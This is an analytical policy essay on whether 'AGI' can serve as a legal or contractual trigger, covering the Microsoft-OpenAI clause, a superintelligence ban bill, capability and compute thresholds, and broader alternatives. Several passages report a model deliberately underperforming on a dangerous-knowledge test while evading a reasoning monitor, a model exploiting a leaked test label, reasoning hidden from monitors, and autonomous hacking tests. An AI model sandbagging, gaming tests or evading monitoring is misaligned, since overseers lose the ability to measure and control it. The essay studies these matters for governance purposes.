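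The panel could reject a premature declaration of AGI, but only OpenAI could start the process. If OpenAI had AGI and wanted to avoid government attention, nobody could force it to declare it. The announcement also did not name the experts or say which definition of AGI they would apply.

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that the AGI definition and process in their contract were unchanged, but on 27 April they dropped both. *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* states that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft will continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both read the quoted phrase as the end of the AGI clause.

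After that, neither company could gain anything under the revenue agreement by declaring or denying AGI. OpenAI gave up a way to end its payments early. In return, it got a cap on those payments and the freedom to sell through any company's cloud. That freedom mattered more by then because Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI.

Each revision of the contract since 2023 made less depend on the term AGI. In 2019, whether Microsoft had any rights at all depended on AGI. By October 2025, several of the terms had a calendar date as a backstop, and by April 2026, dates and a cap had replaced AGI. Microsoft and OpenAI had excellent lawyers, close knowledge of the technology and money at stake, and they found it easier to agree on the year 2030 than to keep a clause about AGI. Their decision is the best evidence available on whether the term works as a contractual trigger.

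### A declaration in September

On 3 September 2026, about four months after the clause ended, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman answered that no contractual trigger depended on the term any longer and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a news report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026).

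The remark is a useful test of what effect the word "AGI" has on its own. The table lists the main pledges, contracts and laws that the remark might have triggered.

| Arrangement | What sets it off | Did the remark set it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's revenue share | Fixed dates and a cap, since April | No |
| OpenAI's pledge to stop and assist | Another project coming close to AGI first | No, since OpenAI was talking about itself |
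| US government review before release | A developer volunteering a model | No |
| European Commission's power to evaluate models | A model reaching the market | No, though the release could |
| Pentagon planning for AGI | Dates set by Congress | No |
| OpenAI's own limits on hacking tools | Its rating of the model's cyber ability | No, the rating did |

The two government entries come from Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. By Brockman's account, American officials looked at Astra and asked for no changes. But that review is voluntary, and the framework behind it expressly disclaims any power to clear a model in advance. Constantin also gives OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems generally smarter than humans, which differs from the definition in its charter, so the company's definition was still unsettled when it declared that AGI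 had arrived.

OpenAI had already slowed Astra's release for extra safety testing and kept its strongest hacking abilities from most users. It would have needed to take these precautions even if Brockman had never mentioned AGI.

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders announced a proposed ban on superintelligence on the same day. The ban was already about to come out, and bills usually take longer than an afternoon to write, so the timing is only weak evidence of a connection.

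Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that a company's announcement of AGI would give governments nothing to act on. They were right about the outcome, but the vagueness of AGI was only part of the reason. A year earlier, a formal declaration would have caused a dispute under the contract, however vague the concept. Under the October terms, the declaration would have gone to the panel, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would have depended on the result. Brockman could speak loosely about AGI in September because the companies had already removed its consequences from their contract.

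### Planning for AGI at the Pentagon

At the end of 2025, Congress passed a law that mentions AGI but doesn't require anyone to say when it arrives. Section 1535 of the US defence act for 2026 orders the Pentagon to create a steering committee on advanced AI. Under the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the committee must write a policy for systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", and study which technologies might lead to such systems. It must also assess whether America's adversaries are pursuing AGI and plan how commanders could override AI systems.

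The section defines "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI. This does surprisingly little harm because all the duties have dates. The Pentagon had to establish the committee by 1 April 2026, the report is due on 31 January 2027, and the committee ends on 31 December 2027. The term AGI only sets the topic for the members' discussions. If they disagree about what it means, they lose a meeting at most, and they may learn which abilities worry them. The question about adversaries is worth giving them because American policy has often assumed the answer.

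*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a legal commentary, argues that the committee could force a busy department to prepare for something it would otherwise neglect, but could just as easily become a box-ticking exercise. Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own. It is required to meet only once every three months, so it may meet just three or four times before it reports, and its senior members may send deputies. At the end of June there was no public evidence that the committee existed, although the Pentagon was not required to announce it.

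The commentary also quotes a January strategy memo in which the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". A committee charged with guardrails will have to work under that instruction, and a better definition of AGI wouldn't help it much. Senator Jim Banks probably helped the committee more by asking the Pentagon in March for a briefing on its plans.

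### Testing the ban on a present-day model

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Far more would depend on its wording, because people who broke it could go to prison for up to 20 years. Its three main parts are a temporary pause on advanced AI, a permanent ban on superintelligence, and a ban on systems with certain warning signs. These parts give very different results for Astra.

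The pause is the simplest to apply. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations and would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips. If each chip could do 10^15 operations a second and achieved 40% of that in practice, the training would have passed the threshold in about three days. We can therefore tell that the pause would cover Astra without knowing how capable it is.

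The ban on superintelligence is much harder to apply. The bill covers a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The second criterion is difficult to test safely. The first depends on which humans and which tasks a court uses for comparison. Astra would probably beat an average adult on most questions in a long written exam on many subjects, but would probably lose to experienced professionals on most jobs that take them a month. Both involve cognitive tasks, so a prosecutor would cite the exam and a defence lawyer would cite the jobs. A court also couldn't determine what counts as "most" tasks without a fixed list, because arithmetic could be divided into a million tasks while running a company was counted as one.

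An earlier version of the bill's definition would have covered Astra more easily. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, released with the September announcement, described superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. That is close to a definition of AGI. Under that wording, Brockman's "I think we're there" would have been close to an admission of having built what the bill would ban. Before introducing the bill, the sponsors replaced "match or exceed" with "exceed" and "a broad range" with "most". The later wording fits the word "superintelligence" better, but the change shows how much a ban's scope can shift while its title stays the same.

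The bill's warning signs, which it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics", matter most in practice. A system would be illegal if it had any one of them, such as being able to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans or modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A court could read the item about deception broadly enough to cover any model that bluffs well in a game such as poker.

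Another sign is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors, in their own press release, describe today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI" and to get round restrictions to hack into computers, which is another sign on the list. Lawyers could argue over whether the doubling that METR found at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but on the sponsors' account they might not need to, since automating research is enough by itself. Developing, possessing, funding or deploying such a system would be an offence, so OpenAI could not keep Astra even for internal use.

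Reason, a libertarian magazine, also makes the weaker objection that the bill punishes systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Governments already ban private possession of many dangerous things, including nerve gas, whether or not anyone has used them. But nerve gas laws name particular chemicals, whereas a developer may not know whether a model has one of the abilities listed in the bill until after training it. Because the bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, a cautious company would avoid training any model that might come close to having those abilities. That may be what the sponsors want, but it would then be more honest to describe the bill as a ban on most frontier AI.

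Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems, which is true because smaller ones would remain legal. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill was unlikely to pass a Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. In November Casar said he would like a "skinny bill" in the next Congress that dealt only with recursive self-improvement, the loop in which AI builds better AI. That target would be narrower than superintelligence, but he would have to define it, because the present bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and doesn't define it.

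### A word that everyone knows

"AGI" and "superintelligence" are vague, but they have the advantage of being better known than any terms a specialist would replace them with. The economist Thomas Schelling once asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't communicate. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The booth was no better than many other places, but each person expected the other to think of it.

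AGI might work the same way. Suppose legislators, company boards and foreign governments would all slow down together, but none will do it alone and they can't agree on a technical threshold. A widely reported announcement of AGI could lead each of them to expect the others to act soon. News that a training run had passed 10^25 operations seems unlikely to move the public or parliaments in this way.

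There is some evidence that a loosely defined term can help people reach agreement. Lawmakers used the term "AGI" to get a planning committee into a defence act that mostly deals with other things. The term also allowed OpenAI and Microsoft to sign an agreement in 2019, when neither could have written a more exact rule, and to work together for years before its vagueness became a nuisance. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a call for a ban on superintelligence, although they probably wouldn't all define it the same way.

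In these cases the word "AGI" gave people a common subject, but it is less useful for coordinating when to act. Schelling's strangers could coordinate on noon because each could look at a clock and knew the other could too. When Brockman announced the AGI era, he invited his listeners to decide for themselves whether it had arrived, and they did. Anyone who had planned to act when AGI arrived would not have known whether the others thought it was time.

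The word "superintelligence" may also hide a disagreement instead of settling it. Sanders and Casar introduced their ban the day after Trump spoke to the UN about winning "super intelligence". They do disagree with Trump about AI, but they weren't talking about the same thing, because he uses the term for all AI. Two governments that defined the word this differently could sign a treaty against superintelligence and discover later that one of them had promised almost nothing.

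An official panel could decide when AGI has arrived. The United States has a similar arrangement for recessions, which are nearly as hard to define as AGI. A committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private non-profit, weighs several kinds of evidence and announces the dates, which most people accept. The companies' expert panel could have had a similar role if it had not depended on OpenAI to call on it. But careful judgment takes time. The committee announced on 1 December 2008 that the United States had entered a recession in December 2007. By then Lehman Brothers had collapsed and Congress had passed a $700 billion rescue for the banks. Officials had acted on what they saw in house prices, lending and bank failures.

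## Can thresholds for specific capabilities work better?

Governments could act on particular warning signs in AI, as officials did in the 2008 crisis, by watching for dangerous abilities and attaching duties to each. A capability threshold is a stated level of one ability, such as cyberattack, at which specified safeguards are required, whether or not the system is AGI.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend this in an appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy*. They would keep AGI out of policy because people use the term in so many ways, and because AI's uneven abilities leave no clear finish line. An AI system could threaten national security, they point out, and still not qualify as AGI because it can't fold clothes. They want policy to depend on three abilities:

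- highly sophisticated cyberattack
- expert-level virology
- fully autonomous AI research and development

An AI system skilled at cyberattacks or virology could let a small group do damage that only states can do now, and one that can do AI research autonomously could start an intelligence explosion. Seven months later, Hendrycks was first author of the definition of AGI that gave GPT-5 a score of 57%. That work is compatible with favoring thresholds for specific capabilities, since a score can be useful to researchers without being a good trigger for a law.

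Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang still use the word "superintelligence", for systems vastly more capable than people at virtually all tasks. This looks inconsistent, because somebody has to decide how many exceptions "virtually all" allows, just as somebody has to interpret "most" in definitions of AGI. Their best defence is that the choice of test hardly matters when AI is vastly better than people, whereas a small change in the test can change the verdict when AI is only roughly as good.

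That defence works for a word that describes a danger but not for one that triggers action, because by the time the gap was obvious in nearly every field it would be too late to act. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang mostly respect this limit, using "superintelligence" for what states should fear and "autonomous AI research" for what they should watch for. Sanders and Casar's bill makes superintelligence itself the offence, so the word is as troublesome there as AGI.

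### Levels instead of a line

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to keep AGI useful as a concept by dividing it into levels. They rate a system on performance and generality. Performance is how well it does compared with people, mostly skilled adults. Generality is whether it does so at one defined task or across a wide range of mental tasks.

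| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Voice assistants | None |
| Expert | Better than 90% of skilled adults | Grammar checkers | None |
| Virtuoso | Better than 99% of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None |
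| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

The grid makes it much easier to see where people disagree. Someone who thinks AGI arrived with ChatGPT and someone who thinks it is years away may have different rows in mind. Morris and colleagues also rate autonomy separately, from a tool that a person controls to an agent that acts on its own, because the danger depends partly on how much freedom people choose to give a system.

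But a system's general level still depends on how well it does at "most" tasks, and Morris and colleagues left the choice of tasks to later work. An overall level can also hide the capabilities that matter most to a regulator. A model that was Competent in general might be Superhuman at finding flaws in software, and a rule that took effect at "Expert AGI" would not cover it. The narrow column is more useful for governance, provided that it covers dangerous tasks rather than ones like chess.

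### What developers test

AI companies have done roughly this in their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and AI self-improvement, which is very close to the list in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Each category has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches "High" until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

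The biology tests show how a score becomes a rating. For High, the danger is a novice who wants to make a known pathogen, and OpenAI thinks the main obstacle is practical skill in the laboratory. It therefore compares the model with experienced scientists at troubleshooting experiments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these results:

| Test | Threshold, based on experts' answers | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
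|---|---|---|---|
| Judging statements about virology experiments | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Fixing errors in published lab procedures | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36% | 48% | 63% |

OpenAI counts refusals as successes because a model that declines to answer may know the answer. Astra passed three of the four thresholds when refusals were counted this way, and only two when they were not. OpenAI rated Astra High as a precaution. So even a narrow, numerical threshold needs judgement, but anyone can see where OpenAI used judgement and dispute it, which was not possible with Huang's declaration that AGI had arrived.

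OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions, but no outsider has a vote.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar policies with different lists of capabilities. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make biological or similar weapons. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own that September. The companies had access to much the same evidence, so the lists evidently reflect their priorities as well as the science.

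### Counting computation

Legislators have mostly avoided measuring abilities. They use compute thresholds, which are amounts of computation used in training above which legal duties apply.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, though its developer can try to persuade the European Commission otherwise. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

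California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has a threshold ten times as high, at 10^26 operations. Developers of models above it must publish a report with each new release and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it, or pay up to $1 million per violation. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model's abilities could cause a catastrophe, which SB 53 defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both laws and applies in some cases to models the company uses only internally.

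Computation is a poor measure of danger, but it is convenient. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and measuring it doesn't require agreement about intelligence. Under the earlier assumptions about Astra's chips, a developer would take about a month to pass the Californian threshold.

However, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. If better methods halved it every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take a tenth as many in about three years and four months. Distillation could shorten that time further. A fixed compute threshold would then miss the dangerous model while still catching large, harmless ones. Such a threshold works best as a way to select which developers have to run tests. SB 53 uses it this way, but leaves the company to decide what result would count as dangerous.

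### How Astra became "Critical"

OpenAI had rated several models High for cyberattack since February 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. By 1 September, it had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

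A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only the goal.

OpenAI began with automated tests. On ExploitBench, a model has to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspected that some of the answers were in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one from 2024 that it had learned in training. OpenAI then built a new version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two unreported flaws.

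Next, experts had Astra attack a browser and an operating system, both widely used and well defended. They monitored it for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but that version turned out to lack some protections, so they asked it to try the official release, which it broke into after another 12 hours. It gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

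Irregular, an outside security firm, also found a large improvement. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on "Hard" challenges rose from 17% to 39%, but neither model solved any of the seven "Elite" ones. The firm saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

Read strictly, the definition requires "many" hardened systems, and this evidence falls somewhat short. OpenAI's experts broke into two, and Irregular found none that Astra could break. OpenAI gave the rating anyway, and was probably right to. Tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, and a company that waited for proof covering many critical systems would be waiting until something close to a disaster happened.

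Besides delaying Astra's release, OpenAI responded to the rating by encrypting saved copies of the model, isolating its research systems more strictly, and requiring Astra to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more often. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

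OpenAI also varied access by user. Defenders use demonstration attacks to check whether a flaw is serious, and Astra complied with requests to build one 92% of the time for approved defenders and 2.4% of the time for ordinary users. A capability threshold makes this kind of response possible because it identifies the danger, whereas nobody would know what to restrict if they were told only that a model was AGI.

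### The December test

In December the UK government's AI Security Institute published evidence relevant to the second way of being Critical. According to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with no deliberate way in, and security specialists had reviewed it. GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer model, broke in on all 12 attempts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before a technical fault stopped its last run, and that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

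Twelve successes in twelve attempts put the true success rate above about 78%, with 95% confidence. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. It also lists three caveats: the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

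The threshold is about ability, so it was right to test the models with their safeguards switched off. The absence of defenders is a more serious limitation, since a real attacker has to avoid being noticed. Still, the institute considered the result consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

OpenAI acted in August. The public evidence came four months later, when a more capable model was already on sale, so safeguards that depended on this test would have come too late. Companies have access to their models first, so for now the earliest warning has to come from them.

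### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic went further and acted on a forecast. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which is met if the company either observes the speed-up or expects it. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It said it was not relying on observations of current models.

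There is a good reason to allow this. Five days earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic's progress had about doubled, but it needed roughly a year of data to make that estimate. A company that waited for that kind of proof would introduce its safeguards about a year after it needed them.

Outsiders can't check a company's expectations, which was also a problem with OpenAI's pledge to assist a rival that was close to AGI. But a mistake does less harm here, because a company that wrongly expects its research to speed up takes some precautions early, whereas OpenAI would have had to stop competing. A company also has more reason to be accurate in a securities filing than in a blog post, because investors can sue over misleading claims.

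Anthropic's rating is hard to compare with OpenAI's, because Anthropic was rating the pace of a whole company, while OpenAI was rating a model by its test scores. In September OpenAI rated Astra below even High for self-improvement. One of its tests used 41 real bugs from the company's own experiments that had taken researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 78%, which was not enough for a High rating. An official who read both documents would not learn whether AI research in general had reached a dangerous speed. More specific thresholds don't remove disagreement about definitions, but they make its source easier to find.

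### Tests that wear out or go wrong

The tests used to judge whether a model has reached a threshold can quickly become too easy. OpenAI has retired both of the tests it used to identify High cyber ability because its models now do too well on them, and it may retire two of the four biology tests for the same reason. A model has already beaten even Zero Energy, which the AI Security Institute had expected to last "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

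Full marks on a saturated test are still good evidence that a model has crossed the threshold, if experts set the test at the right level. But the test can't show how close the model is to the next threshold. Testers can instead have the model look for flaws in real software. It can't have memorised flaws that nobody has found, but this takes expert time, and nobody can repeat the test in quite the same form once the software's maker has fixed the flaws.

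Some tests also contain mistakes. In a biology test that OpenAI has now dropped, a model had to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some versions of Astra worked out that only one would, because the label of a setting in the test software included "single_true".

A company that wants to announce AGI has a reason to train its model for a high score on AGI tests, while a company that wants to avoid safeguards gains from a low score on tests of dangerous abilities. A model that wanted to escape restrictions might also gain from a low score. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told Astra to hide this, a monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it had caught nearly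 all of them.

OpenAI concludes that if a model tried to underperform secretly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Astra did this when instructed to, and there is no evidence that it has done so without being told to. Even so, a low score is now much less reassuring than it was a year ago. A high score is still as informative as before, because a model can't fake a working attack. A sensible rule would therefore let a single high score trigger safeguards and require several kinds of evidence before lifting them.

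Testing a model's abilities can cause the harm that thresholds are meant to prevent. In the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had reduced its agents' safeguards to see their full abilities. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Thresholds protect least during testing, because the strictest safeguards start only after someone has measured the ability.

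OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, proposes a partial remedy. Before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), a developer would have to document why the run was safe, whether or not a test had found signs of danger. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admits that safety cases for AI can't yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft.

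### What a list leaves out

Thresholds for separate abilities can miss risks that come from combining those abilities. Suppose an attack has three steps and a model succeeds at each of them half the time, so it completes the whole attack 12.5% of the time. If its success rate at each step rises to 80%, it completes the attack 51% of the time. The attack is then about four times as likely to succeed, but a threshold of 90% on each step would not have triggered. Tests of whole attacks, such as Zero Energy, avoid this problem, but only for combinations that somebody has thought to test.

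Astra is a real example. OpenAI's cyber safeguards rely partly on monitors that read the model's written reasoning. The AI Security Institute found that Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes without writing down any reasoning, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though Astra may have seen some of the problems before. It was also much better at following instructions about what its reasoning should contain. Neither ability has its own category in the framework, yet both could weaken a safeguard that the cyber category requires. OpenAI did report the problem, so its testers were looking beyond the framework's categories.

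Developers can add such abilities as they discover them, and OpenAI now wants companies' first shared check to measure how well people can monitor a model. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* notes that the proposal leaves open where the threshold would be and how a developer would pass it. The proposal would also limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, partly by tracking perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. This would bring back thresholds for general ability, but as a series instead of a single one. A general measure is less likely to miss a model that combines skills, but it doesn't show which danger to prepare for, so the two kinds of threshold would work better together than either alone.

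### Marking their own work

Companies can also change the rules. OpenAI calls its framework a "living document", and began its August rewrite just as it was preparing to release a model that might reach the highest threshold. The framework needed revising, since most of the text dated from December 2023, but the timing is a reason not to give the company the benefit of the doubt. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI was reported that same week to have disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, which the company disputes.

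The Astra rating is the best evidence against the claim that companies will always rate their own models leniently. OpenAI gave the model its most restrictive rating, although the evidence could have supported a lower one, and postponed valuable work as a result. But one case does not establish a pattern, and this one came just after an embarrassing breach.

Public disclosure restrains companies somewhat. Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The company can still weaken its thresholds, but it must do so publicly. Astra's release showed that regulators have little power over a model before it is on sale. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can run evaluations before release. These institutions would also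 need enough time. The AI Security Institute could not finish its tests of how easily Astra might evade monitoring when acting as an agent, and it noted that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

### A new target to race for

Any threshold can become a goal. The automated AI researcher that OpenAI wants to build nearly matches the third item on the danger list in *Superintelligence Strategy*. A Critical rating in cyberattack also makes a model more attractive to security firms, which want the one that finds the most flaws. Replacing AGI with three narrower thresholds might produce a race toward each of them.

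But companies wanted these abilities before anyone set thresholds for them. With a threshold in place, reaching them also brings delays, restricted access and the need to spend computing power on monitoring. Declaring AGI has brought prestige and, since the Microsoft clause ended, almost no obligations. A developer that crosses a capability threshold gets some of that prestige but also takes on expensive duties, so it has less reason to hurry, at least as long as its rivals face the same duties.

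The AI Security Institute found that in 2025 models that anyone can download were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models in cyberattack ability. It later measured smaller gaps, but warned that these might not hold after the latest advances. If the gap were six months, a model with GPT-6 Astra's abilities and no effective safeguards could be available to everyone by about March 2027. OpenAI's threshold would then have given defenders half a year to repair their systems, and the value of that time would depend on how hospitals, banks and power companies used it. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is already urging organisations to reassess their resilience.

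## Which alternatives look beyond the abilities of a single system?

Some researchers want governments to monitor something other than the abilities of a single AI system. They propose tracking AI's effects on the world, what many systems do together, how well institutions withstand shocks, or whether AI serves the goals people actually have. Six months' warning of a dangerous model, for example, helps a hospital only if it can repair its computers in that time, which no test of the model will show. If AI improves very fast, any of these alternatives could produce results too late.

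### Judging AI by its effects

"Transformative AI" is the best-known term that avoids comparing AI with people. Karnofsky, who was helping to decide what the foundation Open Philanthropy should fund, defined it in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. An AI system could qualify despite large gaps in its abilities. For example, it might speed up science enormously by proposing hypotheses and designing experiments, even if it was very bad at most other work.

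Karnofsky admitted that this left a great deal to judgement, so he added a more detailed definition. Under it, AI is transformative if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- It can do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that later drives such a transition.
- It can do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or earned more than half of the world's wages, without help and for about what people cost.
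- It is itself the technology that drives the transition, as autonomous weapons or surveillance might be.

Only the condition about jobs could be checked before a transition happens, and it is as hard to test as the definition in OpenAI's charter. One improvement on the charter is that Karnofsky fixed the list of jobs at 2016, so the standard doesn't change when people leave automated work for new occupations.

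Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI arriving within 20 years at 10% or more. That was enough to justify spending money on the risks, and no one had to certify that transformative AI had arrived. The concept works well for decisions like this, where a modest probability is reason enough to prepare.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) thought that people were using "transformative" for very different amounts of change, so *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* divides transformative change into three levels. Change at all three levels is practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. The adoption of electricity is an example, because hospitals and food supplies now depend on it.

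| Level | How far the change reaches | Historical comparison | AI that might cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Mainly one field, such as warfare | Nuclear weapons | Surveillance or drone swarms using the AI of the time |
| Transformative | Most important parts of life | Electricity | Much better language models |
| Radically transformative | Enough to change the long-run trend in wealth and health | The industrial revolution | AI that does most economically relevant tasks, as one system or many |

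An official using these levels would ask whether a later government could reverse each new use of AI. For example, a city council considering face recognition on every street would have to think about how its successors could remove the cameras once the police had reorganised around them. The council could ask this at any time, whatever anyone believed about AGI.

A transformation is hard to confirm while it is under way. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone date Britain's industrial revolution from the middle of the eighteenth century to the middle of the nineteenth, but the phrase became common in English only in the 1880s. They suggest a widespread rise in productivity as the indicator for the middle level. But Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues note in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that when firms reorganise around a new technology, measured productivity can fall before it rises. A finance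 ministry might therefore mistake the start of the transformation for a slump.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone partly avoid this problem by defining each level by AI's potential to cause change, since nobody can be certain of the effects in advance. This lets officials act early, but they then have to defend a forecast, and reliance on forecasts made OpenAI's pledge to assist a rival so hard to enforce. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also concede that radical change might come without smaller changes to warn of it. They recommend preparing for several scenarios, which is sensible advice for planners but doesn't give legislators a trigger to write into law.

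### Many systems instead of one

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, objected to the assumption that general intelligence has to belong to one machine. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a growing collection of services that translate, design, write programs and so on, including one that develops new services. He called this Comprehensive AI Services. In a talk the year before (EA Global, *Reframing Superintelligence*, 2018), he explained that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI. He avoided the term AGI because people generally use it to mean an agent with its own goals.

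Drexler's account includes an intelligence explosion. Developers can automate the tasks of AI research one after another, using separate tools. These tools then help to produce better tools, and progress speeds up without any machine rewriting itself. An official who accepted this account would track how much of AI development is automated across all systems. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development work would be more useful to that official than any model's score on a test for AGI.

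Critics answer that people will build unified agents anyway. A business owner would like to give an AI a whole goal, such as making money, and an army whose AI services have to coordinate might lose to one with a single fast decision-maker. Drexler accepted that unified agents would become easier to build, but he thought there would be less reason to build them because services could do the same work. He also thought they would probably emerge in a world where existing services could help control them. Large language models have weakened this argument. Drexler expected developers to build broad ability by combining specialized components, but one model can now translate, plan and write code, so a set of services and a general system can be the same model with different instructions.

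Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the idea to agents. They suggest that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of systems, none of which is AGI. In their example, one agent receives a request for a financial report. It asks a second to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to write code that analyses the trend, then combines the results. The group can produce a report that no member could have produced alone. Cost also favours using a group, because the most capable model is too expensive for most tasks and a cheaper specialist is often good enough.

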